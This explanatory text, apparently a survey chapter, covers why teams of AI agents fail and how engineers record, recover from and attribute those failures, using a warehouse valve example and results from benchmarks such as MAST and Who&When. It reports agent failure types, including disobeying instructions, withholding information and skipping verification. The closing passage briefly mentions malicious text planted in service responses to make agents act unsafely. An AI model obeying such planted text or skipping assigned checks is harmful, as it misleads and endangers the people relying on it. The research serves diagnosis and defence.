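| Reporting | R reports to P on arrival and at the end. If the label isn't a 3, R stops and alerts the human operator |

Authority is separate from capability. R can close valve 8, but it shouldn't have permission to. In the failed run, P ordered R to close the valve in the photograph. If the order had also included the number 3, R could have used its camera to notice that the label didn't match.

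A program in R's controller could enforce the permission by refusing to turn any valve except valve 3. To stop R from turning valve 8, the program would have to get valve 3's position from an independent source, such as the building plan, because a position based on V's reading would allow the same mistake.

### A proposed framework for delegation

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegating is more than splitting up a job, because it also transfers authority and responsibility. Their framework has five requirements and nine components:

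| Requirement | Components | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic assessment | Task decomposition, task assignment | Split the job and match each piece to an agent's current abilities and workload |
| Adaptive execution | Adaptive coordination | Change the plan or the agent while work is under way |
| Structural transparency | Monitoring, verifiable completion | Follow progress and check results before accepting them |
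| Scalable market coordination | Trust and reputation, multi-objective optimisation | Choose between bidders by record, cost, speed and privacy |
| Systemic resilience | Security, permission handling | Limit the damage from a faulty or dishonest agent |

Under a rule called *contract-first decomposition*, an agent may delegate work only if someone can verify the result. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent splits it further. For example, "make the warehouse safe" has no clear test, so the agent could split it into smaller tasks such as "close valve 3", which a flow meter can check, and taking a gas reading, which another sensor can check.

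Checking every piece doesn't guarantee that the whole is right. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trip with a $3,000 budget. The chosen lodging costs $2,880 and the transport $720. Each is valid on its own, but together they cost $3,600. The agent that splits a job therefore has to keep a test for the combined result. Splitting also adds handovers, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, low-risk tasks should skip the process when the overhead of negotiation and checking would outweigh the task's value.

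Permissions should shrink as work moves down a chain. P may control every valve in the building, but it would give R access only to valve 3, and only until the task ends. A fault in R then can't affect the rest of the building.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn about a *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions that an agent carries out without question. A small mistake can pass through many agents in a long chain this way. This happened in the warehouse, where V's misreading got past P, C and R because none of them compared it with the photograph.

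Their remedy is for agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it. But people who are constantly asked to confirm requests may start approving them without looking, so how often an agent asks should depend on the uncertainty and the stakes. An agent has good reason to ask before closing a valve next to the sprinkler valve, but probably not before photographing the ceiling.

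Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiment or working implementation, so their paper provides no evidence that orchestrators can write good tests, that agents would question the right requests or that the checks would prevent enough failures to justify the extra work. They do identify a practical gap in A2A, which has no standard field for proof that a task is complete. They suggest adding one so that both agents agree on the required evidence before work starts.

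### Where teams of language models fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of failure types built from records of real runs, or traces. Human experts studied 150 traces and refined the definitions until independent annotators largely agreed on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77.

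| Group | Failure type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.35%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
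| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |

The percentages are shares of all labelled failures, so the table doesn't mean that 15.7% of runs repeated a step. They come from the October 2025 version of the paper. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system of automatic checks at handovers, notes that the percentages changed between versions.

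*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links the three groups to three places to check: the instructions to each agent, the handovers between agents and the final test of completion. The match is only rough, because an agent that disobeys a task's requirements gets the same label whether its instructions were unclear or it ignored clear ones.

Adding up individual failure types gives a better idea of what a good handover could prevent. In about 36% of the failures, an agent doesn't know when to stop, stops too early or checks the result badly. A clear test of completion addresses these directly. In just under 10%, an agent doesn't ask for clarification, withholds information or ignores another agent's input, so better messages alone would not prevent most of the failures.

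In the warehouse, P disobeyed a requirement when it skipped the second reading, and C failed to verify the result. V's misreading doesn't fit any of the 14 types well, because it is an ordinary perception error rather than a coordination problem.

The share of each failure type may differ for agents with separate owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps, lost conversations and restarts depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Those three types make up 20.7% of the failures in MAST. Agents with separate owners have other problems, such as a useful capability that nobody discovers.

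Incorrect verification remains a warning sign in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Since incorrect verification also occurs in successful runs, finding it in a trace doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

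Cemri and colleagues also tried to prevent failures by changing two systems. ChatDev writes software using models in roles such as chief executive and programmer. AG2 is a general framework, which they used for mathematics problems. They first improved the prompts, for example by clarifying the roles in ChatDev. They then restructured the systems so that ChatDev repeated its reviews until a senior agent approved the work, and AG2 had a separate verification agent.

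| Test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.83% |

The largest gains came from a test with only 32 tasks, where ChatDev went from 8 successes to 11 and then 13, still failing at 19. Better prompts helped in every test and are easy to try, so they are a sensible first step.

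### The minimum record

A team should start recording before anything fails, because it can't recover most of this information afterwards. For each step, the record should include:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Agent and exact model version | An update can change an agent's behaviour |
| Full input, including images and standing rules | Shows whether the agent or its input was wrong |
| Full output | Shows what the next agent received |
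| Tool calls and their results | Reveals a faulty tool or a missing call |
| State of the environment | Lets engineers restart the run from that step |
| Random seed and model settings | Helps to reproduce the output |
| Who delegated the task, and with what authority | Separates an agent's own decision from an order |
| Capability data used for the assignment, with its date | Reveals errors such as the camera wrongly listed for S |

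*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends also storing the agent's reasoning and recording the action it proposed separately from the action it took. The reasoning can provide clues, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines common names for model and tool calls, so the same program can analyse records from different systems.

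Saving the seed doesn't guarantee the same output again. Sun and colleagues point out that even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, a model on a remote server may answer differently the next time. The team running the agents therefore has to save the original output as well.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to a hash of its model to reveal when someone has swapped the model. A hash is a short code that changes when the model's files change. The identity would also include the responsible person and the period for which the agent has authority. A warehouse can calculate the hash of a model on its own computers, but it has to rely on the provider for the hash of a model it uses remotely.

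For steps 2 to 4 of the failed run, the record could look like this, with invented version names and seeds:

| | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | V, vision model 2.1 | P, planner 4.0 | C, checker 1.3 |
| Delegated by | P | Human operator | Human operator |
| Authority | Read labels | Give orders that C has approved | Approve or reject P's orders |
| Input | Photo 17; "Which valve is this?" | "Valve 3"; rule: get a second reading before ordering a closure | P's plan; V's reading; photo 17; rule: compare the reading with the photo |
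| Output | "Valve 3" | "R: close the valve in photo 17" | "Approved" |
| Tool calls and results | Opened photo 17 | None | None |
| Environment | Valves 3 and 8 open, water rising | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Seed, temperature | 4127, 0 | 882, 0 | 56, 0 |
| Capability data | V: reads labels, 90% correct in tests | R: 60 N grip, 1.2 m reach, 7 minutes for the valve | C: checks readings against photos |

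Photo 17 shows a clear 8, so V misread it. The other two errors are omissions, which are harder to find because they leave no wrong output. They can be found only because the record includes both the rules and a complete list of tool calls. The rules required P to get a second reading and C to compare the reading with the photo, but the list shows that P never requested a second reading and C never opened the photo.

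Huo and colleagues note that the record of a single long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. Nobody knows in advance which details will matter, so it makes sense to keep the full record and give engineers a searchable summary.

### Noticing that an agent is stuck

A time limit is the simplest way to detect a stalled agent, but it can't distinguish a slow agent from a stalled one. Dittany, the system from Sun and colleagues, instead checks after each update whether the agent has produced a new usable result, met another requirement or ruled out an option. Three checks in a row without such progress count as a stall. The count pauses while an agent waits for another agent's result, so R wouldn't count as stalled while waiting for a gas reading.

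*ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) monitors signs of trouble such as failed tool calls and repeated calls to the same agent. If an orchestrator makes eight calls to three agents, five of the calls are repeats, so the loop index is 5/8, or 0.63. A high value may indicate a loop, but it may also come from a checker that has to approve every step. The system therefore waits until a problem persists over several checks before adding advice to the agent's next prompt.

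In tests with two small language models on a sales process and on tasks in everyday apps, ResonAct increased the share of completed tasks by 4.8 to 10 percentage points. But it also raised false alarms on 42% to 73% of healthy runs. That may be acceptable if an alarm only adds advice to a prompt, but stopping half of the healthy robots in a team would not be.

### Retry, repair or transfer

The right response to a failure depends on its cause, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) argues. Retrying can fix a temporary timeout but not outdated information.

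| Problem | Response | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | Retry | V's server doesn't answer, so P asks again |
| Bad or missing input | Repair the input, then retry | The photo is blurred, so D takes another |
| The agent can no longer do the task | Transfer | R's arm breaks, so S closes the valve |
| The plan is wrong | Replan | The valve is stuck, so the team looks for another one upstream |

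A retry should repeat as little work as possible. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) found that splitting a job into a fixed series of steps could make retries more expensive, because one failure caused other steps to run again. In one case, retries cost 80.5% more than with a single prompt. Rerunning only the failed step avoids this repeated work if the step's inputs are still valid.

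Physical actions need more care. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) separates internal data, which a system can rebuild, from outside effects, which need compensation. After the failed warehouse run, P can discard V's reading, but a robot has to reopen valve 8. Tomašev and colleagues would allow automatic reassignment when a failure is reversible, but would stop the work or call a person when it is irreversible and high-stakes.

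Repair and transfer can also be combined. Suppose R's gripper jams after 3 of the 7 minutes it needs at valve 3. S is 2 minutes away and would need its full 15 minutes, so a transfer takes 17. Resetting the gripper takes 4 minutes and works 70% of the time, and R then needs 4 more minutes to finish. Trying the reset first takes 8 minutes if it works and 21 if it fails and S takes over, or 11.9 on average. If S drives to the valve during the reset, the worst case falls to 19 minutes.

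Before the transfer, P has to check S as carefully as it checked R. S has enough grip and reach for the valve but no camera, so D would have to confirm the label. If S is busy reading the gas level, another agent has to take over that task. P should also cancel R's permission before giving S permission, and tell S how far R has already turned the valve.

Sometimes no other agent can take over a task. If R breaks down before the team moves the pump, P should call a person, because S can't lift 12 kg and D has no arm. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a system that chooses the operator based on skills, past success with robot failures and current workload.

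A faulty robot may still be useful for other work. R, for example, can still take photographs when its gripper is jammed. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lists three options: giving the robot lower priority, barring it from some tasks or removing it for a while. A short waiting period after each reassignment helps to stop two robots from passing a task back and forth.

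### A recovery system under test

Dittany chooses between two kinds of repair. If an agent has the inputs it needs, *local repair* corrects or repeats that agent's action, or switches to another method. If an input is missing, *plan repair* adds or changes tasks. In the trip example, no available lodging fits the remaining budget of $2,280, so Dittany adds a search but keeps the chosen route and transport. Dittany checks that a substitute method can produce the required result, then checks the result before other agents use it.

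Sun and colleagues tested it on 9,000 tasks in 30 applications, including research, software and travel planning. All the applications ran on the same language model.

| Version | Tasks completed correctly | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery system | 58.01% | 318 |
| Local repair only | 52.54% | 326 |
| Plan repair only | 69.17% | 451 |
| Both | 84.76% | 375 |

Local repair, which corrects single actions, did worse on its own than no recovery system. Adding it to plan repair raised accuracy and reduced token use, probably because small corrections made some larger changes unnecessary. *Reflexion*, an older method in which a system criticises its own attempt and tries again, reached 63.48% accuracy and used 32% more tokens than Dittany.

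Dittany completed 2,838 of the 3,779 tasks that had failed without it, but it missed about a fifth of the runs that contained failures. It also failed at 431 (about 8%) of the tasks that had succeeded without it. A team considering such a system should therefore test it on work that already goes well, not only on past failures.

More than half of the average gain of 26.74 percentage points comes from five applications that originally succeeded at most 20.3% of the time. In one of them, which analyses shares, 279 of the 300 reports failed to meet a requirement about price volatility, and Dittany corrected 276 of them. A developer who noticed the pattern might have fixed the application with one change.

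The language model that ran the applications also graded the answers that ordinary code couldn't check, so the answers and the grades may share some errors. Sun and colleagues also estimated part of the token use. None of the applications controlled a robot, and the researchers note that effects outside the software can prevent the checks needed to continue safely. In the warehouse, Dittany's checks would need a flow meter or a camera to tell whether R had left the valve half closed.

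## Find the responsible agent and step from the record

Correcting V's misreading, P's omission or C's approval would have prevented the warehouse run from failing. An engineer who has to name a single agent and step therefore needs a rule for choosing among the three, and two published rules lead to different agents.

### Two rules for one failure

Zhang and colleagues express their test for a decisive error as a formula, for runs in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i, t) be the run after correcting the mistake that agent i made at step t. The mistake is decisive if

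Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the rule is to choose the one with the smallest t. The decisive errors in the warehouse run are (V, 2), (P, 3) and (C, 4), so V is responsible. Zhang and colleagues use this rule in Who&When, a collection of failed runs with expert labels.

Chen and colleagues use a different rule in TraceElephant, a later collection. They pick the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

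t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails.

After V's misreading, the team could still succeed because P had to get a second reading. When P skipped it, C could still reject the plan. Once C approved the plan, no other agent had the job of checking the label, so C is responsible. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent invents a fact and a verifier should catch it two steps later. If the verifier misses it, they hold the verifier responsible.

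This depends on what counts as feasible. R has a camera and might have noticed the 8 on the label. If that counts as feasible, failure wasn't inevitable until R turned the valve. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering each agent's role, and checking the label wasn't part of R's role because nobody had told it to. Their rule therefore works only if the record includes who had to check what.

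Neither rule picks P, although P broke an explicit instruction. Picking the earliest error helps find where mistakes enter a system, and picking the missed safeguard helps find weak checks. But accuracy under one rule can't be compared directly with accuracy under the other, because a method that answers "V" for this run would be right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant.

### Three ways to read a log

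Who&When contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. Of these failures, 126 come from systems that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically, one for each question. Their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents that do tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Its logs average about 50 steps and can reach 130.

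Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. They read the logs and discussed doubtful cases but didn't rerun the systems with the mistakes corrected, so the labels are judgements about what a correction would have done.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the labelled agent and step:

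- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and decides whether it contains the mistake. It stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then splits that half again until one step is left.

In the warehouse, a model reading step by step would stop at V if it had the photo. If it had only the text, V's answer would look normal, and the model might continue to P's missing second reading. Binary search would first choose between steps 1–3 and steps 4–5. It needs at most eight decisions for a 130-step log, but it can't correct a wrong choice of half.

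The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged over both sets of logs and over tests with and without the correct answer to the team's task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These were the starting figures in 2025. The model was best at identifying the responsible agent when it saw the whole log, but it then found the exact step less often than random guessing would. It was best at finding the step when it read the log step by step, though this beat random guessing by only 2.6 percentage points.

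On the long logs, combining the two methods raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens instead of 88,000. The model first chose an agent from the whole log and then went through only that agent's steps. The three basic methods almost never found the exact step in logs of more than about 90 steps.

The answers could still be useful as a rough guide. On the long logs, the method that reads the whole log at once came within five steps of the labeled step 43.1% of the time. When the answers were totaled across all the Magentic-One failures, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the decisive error most often. A developer deciding which agent to improve first may be able to use such totals even if many individual diagnoses are wrong.

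### What missing inputs hide

The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, nobody could reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

TraceElephant ran three systems on 380 tasks and kept the 220 runs that failed. Two of the systems are the ones in Who&When. The third, SWE-Agent, is a single agent that repairs software, and its planning and tool-use components take the place of separate agents. The traces include instructions, messages, tool results and each system's design.

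The best method that worked from the trace alone used a model that could look up parts of the trace as needed. With the correct answer available, it named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Chen and colleagues then removed information from the same traces:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
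|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs reduced step accuracy by more than a third. This is good evidence for recording them, because the failures and the method stayed the same.

Early mistakes are hard to find even with full traces. In Magentic-One, the method found 8% of the labelled steps that fell in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan can look reasonable until a later search fails. Since most of Magentic-One's decisive errors occur early, an engineer should look for an earlier cause before accepting a diagnosis that names a late step.

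### Training a tracer

A model trained on many labelled failures might do better than a general one, but each label takes 27 minutes of expert time, so labelling thousands of examples would be expensive. AgenTracer creates its labels automatically. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that AgenTracer finds decisive errors by replaying failed runs with changes, and also inserts faults into runs. It then trains a model with 8 billion parameters using reinforcement learning.

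In the warehouse, a program could take a successful simulated run, change V's correct "valve 8" to "valve 3" and check that the run now fails. It could then label V at step 2 as responsible without an expert. However, inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

AgenTracer's reported step accuracy on Who&When is 37.3% for the short logs and 20.7% for the long ones, which would be about 32% overall. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) measured 26.6% overall for AgenTracer in its own test, so the accuracy seems to depend on how the test is set up.

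Jiang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on AgenTracer's collection of failures. It found 63.3% of the labelled steps in new runs from that collection, but only 20.1% in Who&When without further training. When they gave its predictions as hints to a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model's accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%. On unfamiliar systems, a trained tracer may therefore be more useful for suggesting candidates than for giving the final answer.

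### Comparing repeated runs

FAMAS, another method, runs a failed task many times and compares the runs. It adapts *spectrum analysis*, a technique from software debugging that looks for actions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. A standard score from that field, the Ochiai score, shows the idea:

score = f / √(F × (f + s))

Here F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of those that contain the action, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose engineers simulate the warehouse job 20 times and it fails 8 times. V misreads this photo every time, but P often gets a second reading and C sometimes does its check.

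| Action | Failed runs | Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R closes valve 8 (the sprinkler valve) instead of valve 3 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 1.00 |
| P skips the second reading | 8 of 8 | 3 of 12 | 0.85 |
| C approves without opening the photo | 8 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 0.78 |
| V misreads the label | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 0.63 |

R's action scores highest, but it results from the mistakes rather than causing them, so an engineer has to exclude such results first. P then scores higher than V and C. V scores lowest because it makes the same mistake in every run, and comparing runs can't distinguish a constant mistake from normal behavior. The method is therefore best at finding mistakes that happen only in some runs. It also requires a task the team can safely repeat.

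### Following the dependencies

A dependency graph connects each step to the earlier steps that influenced it. If a robot's gas reading during the warehouse run had no effect on the choice of valve, the graph would have no path from that reading to the failure, and a tracer could ignore it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have language models build and search such a graph:

1. A model lists the steps that look wrong and gives a reason for each.
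2. It draws an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the later step needed the earlier one and that the earlier step was enough to bring it about.
3. It uses the graph, the log and the correct answer to the task to choose a suspect.
4. A second model writes corrected versions of the steps and predicts how the outcome would change. It follows the arrows backwards and forwards from the suspect as long as it finds steps whose correction would help.
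5. The method chooses the decisive error from the steps this search has found.

For the fourth step, let S(i) be how closely the predicted outcome matches the correct one after correcting steps 1 to i. The gain from correcting step i is S(i) − S(i − 1). In the warehouse, correcting V's reading would be enough to lead R to the right valve, so V would get the whole gain. P and C would get none, even though correcting either of them alone would also have made the run succeed. The score therefore tends to be highest for the earliest decisive error.

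In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a team of agents had to find a missing character in a computer program. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and at step 12 another agent made up an answer based on them. The graph first led to step 9, but the search then moved to step 12, the step labelled as the error.

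The second stage is slow. The full method took about 300 seconds and found 32.7% of the labelled steps, averaged over several models and both sets of logs. Without the second stage, it took 32 seconds and found 30.1%. Most of the benefit comes from the first stage, so a team with many failures to examine could reasonably use only that stage. Both stages rely on a model's predictions of what a correction would do, and neither reruns the system.

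### The best results in late 2026

By late 2026, several methods were finding about half of the labelled steps in Who&When's short logs and about a third in the long ones.

Some of the progress came from better instructions for the same model. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o make a short list of suspect steps, looking particularly for agents exceeding their authority and for repeated commands, and then reread the whole log with that list. On the long logs, accuracy was 27.8% with this list and 14.8% with a random one. On the short logs, it was 33.3% with this list and 31.8% with a random one, so most of the improvement there must have come from something other than choosing good suspects.

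ReCast, from Jin and colleagues, feeds the log to an existing language model and uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the log. A small network trained on 2,540 other runs turns these numbers into a score for each step.

Newer models also do well with simple prompts. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several. Their test data appears to be half of Who&When, since their percentages fit test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs.

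| Method | Short logs | Long logs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 25.5% | 8.8% | Better of the tests with and without the correct answer |
| GPT-4o with a list of suspects (Sun and colleagues) | 33.3% | 27.8% | No correct answer |
| DCFA (Wang and colleagues) | 53.2% | 24.1% | Correct answer; best of six models for each set |
| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4% | 33.3% | Trained on other runs |
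| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% | Apparently 63 and 28 logs |
| Opus 4.8, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% | Apparently 63 and 28 logs |

The differences between the top methods are too small to rank them, especially for the long logs. Opus 4.8's 39.3% would be 11 out of 28 logs, and with so few, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. The test conditions also differ, since DCFA used the correct answer, which engineers often don't have when a real system fails.

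Still, a simple prompt to a strong model now does about as well as the specialised methods, so it is worth trying first. The choice of model makes a large difference. When Jin and colleagues tested Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, it found only 32.0% of the responsible steps in the short logs and 19.0% in the long ones.

ReCast did much better when its training and test runs came from the same benchmark, reaching 84.1% on one benchmark and 91.4% on another. On TraceElephant, where it had not been trained on runs from the same benchmark, it found 35.7% of the responsible steps in Captain-Agent's runs and 27.0% in Magentic-One's. A company with many labelled failures from its own system might therefore expect better results than those in the table.

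### Steps that a model encodes but doesn't report

A model may name the wrong step even though its activations contain enough information to find the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with seven small models, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that gives each step a score:

s(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at the end of a step, adjusted to a common scale. Training on labelled logs sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe's prediction is the step with the highest score.

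The probes beat the best of three prompts for every model on both sets of logs. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, prompting found at most 14.3% of the responsible steps in the short logs, while a probe found 47.6%. In the long logs, prompting found at most 7.1% and a probe found 28.6%.

The researchers then tried to get the models to use this information in their answers. With a method they call *grafting*, they identified the parts of each model that focused on the failing step and the parts that strongly affected its answer, and connected them while the model was running. Grafting raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on the short logs and 10.7% on the long ones, and beat the best prompt for all seven models.

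The probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model didn't, so the probe may have picked up clues such as which kinds of steps usually get the label. The gap between probing and prompting therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model has worked out the cause and failed to report it. The grafting result is stronger evidence because the final answer comes from the model itself, although the choice of which parts to connect also relied on labelled logs.

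It is also unclear whether large models have the same gap. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the steps in the short logs, more than any of the probes on the small models did. Probing it would require access to its activations, which users of a commercial model normally don't have.

### When experts choose different steps

All these scores assume that the label is right and that it is the only acceptable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that drops the second assumption. Three experts independently examined 289 logs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. They also explained each choice and described what the agent should have done instead.

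The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, sometimes because they had different ideas of a good strategy. If one expert expects a team to search the web first and another thinks it can start by writing code, they may see the first mistake in different places.

MP-Bench keeps these differences and ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them. Suppose one expert marks V and P in the warehouse run, another marks P and C, and a third marks only P. P would rank first with 100% agreement, ahead of V and C with 33% each, although neither single-label rule picks P.

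One study reports that language models, when asked several times, find many of the steps that experts mark and give similar reasons. It concludes that earlier tests underestimated the models, which is probably true to some extent, because tests that accept only a single label count a reasonable alternative as an error.

But accepting more answers makes guessing easier. If three experts each mark a different step in a ten-step log, a random guess matches one of them 30% of the time instead of 10%. Asking a model several times raises its chances further. A fair comparison would give random guesses the same number of attempts.

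The experts also disagreed partly because of their instructions, under which two experts could agree on the earliest decisive error and still mark different later steps. TraceElephant gave its experts a more specific rule, and their first independent answers had an agreement score of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A clear rule seems to allow substantial agreement, but some failures will still have more than one defensible answer.

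### A rule that doesn't read the log

A method can also score well without finding any causes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested agents that serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. On three sets of failures, a method that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

This is because of how the benchmark, SILENT-Bench, labels failures. It divides them into harmful actions, which make the customer's goal unreachable, and omissions, where the agent stops too early. An omission has no step that makes the goal unreachable, so by convention the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. In a set with more harmful actions, always naming the last step was right only 15% of the time.

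Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check 596 failures for a step after which the goal was out of reach. They found such a step in only 66 of the failures (11.1%). The share was 2.3% for the shop and 36.4% for the airline. It also varied on other benchmarks, reaching 87.4% for a telephone company's customer service, so 11.1% isn't a general figure for agents.

The other 530 failures may still have had a decisive error as Zhang and colleagues define it. If an agent gives up while success is still possible, replacing that decision with the right next action could make the run succeed. The replay test checks for a point of no return, which is closer to TraceElephant's rule. The result shows that many failures have no such point, so a benchmark should state how it labels them.

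Some of the low scores also arise because the model and the labels follow different rules for choosing the step. On one set, a language model found the labelled step 41% of the time. After the researchers told it to name the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose to 85%, still below the 88% achieved by always naming the last step.

They therefore recommend reporting the *positional lift*:

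L = the method's accuracy − the accuracy of the best positional rule

Each positional rule always selects the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. To avoid choosing the best rule with hindsight, one chooses it on a random half of the runs, tests it on the other half and averages the results over many such splits.

On Who&When, the best positional rules score only about 16% on the short logs and 12% on the long ones. On the long logs, GPT-4o reached at most 8.8% with the three basic methods, about 3 points below the positional rule, and the combined method only matched the rule, at 12.3%. ReCast beats the best positional rules by about 29 points on the short logs and 21 on the long ones. The objection is therefore serious for the early results on long logs and for benchmarks with many omissions, but it doesn't explain the recent progress on Who&When.

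### How to report a diagnosis

A tool that finds the right step between a third and half of the time should report a ranked list rather than a single step, because the labelled step is often near the top. On Captain-Agent's runs, ReCast ranked it first 35.7% of the time and in the top five 78.0% of the time. Random guessing would also improve with five tries. A single random guess was right 12.6% of the time, so five different ones could have included the labelled step up to about 63% of the time.

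Asking the model several times shows how stable the ranking is. Suppose an engineer has a model read the warehouse record ten times and asks for the earliest decisive error. The report could look like this:

| Rank | Agent and step | Answers out of 10 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V, step 2 | 5 | Photo 17 shows an 8, but V reported a 3 |
| 2 | C, step 4 | 3 | C approved the plan without opening photo 17 |
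| 3 | P, step 3 | 2 | P's rules required a second reading, but P made no tool call |

The report should state which labelling rule the engineer used, because a rule based on the missed safeguard would probably move C to the top. Adding the type of mistake, for example from the MAST list, can help group similar failures. The engineer should also check the evidence directly. Opening photo 17 takes a few seconds and shows whether V misread it.

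A model may repeat the same mistake each time, so getting V in five answers out of ten doesn't mean V has a 50% chance of being right. A second model may find different problems.

The report should include the method's results on earlier failures from the same system, so that readers can judge how far to trust the ranking. For example, if the method found the labelled step in 40 of 100 past failures and the best positional rule found it in 25, the method's lift is 15 percentage points. The report should also give the margin of error and separate figures for short and long logs, since a method that works on ten steps may be almost useless on a hundred.

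## Test the diagnosis by changing a step and running again

A log shows which mistakes came before a failure, but not which of them affected the outcome. In the failed warehouse run, C approved the plan without opening the photo. Of the 20 simulated runs, 12 succeeded, and C made the same mistake in 5 of those, so it doesn't always lead to failure.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading finished logs can't separate the causes of a failure from things that only accompany it. Their example is a collection of tests that use malicious text to try to make agents do something unsafe. The text had arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the test designers had put it there in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high share doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

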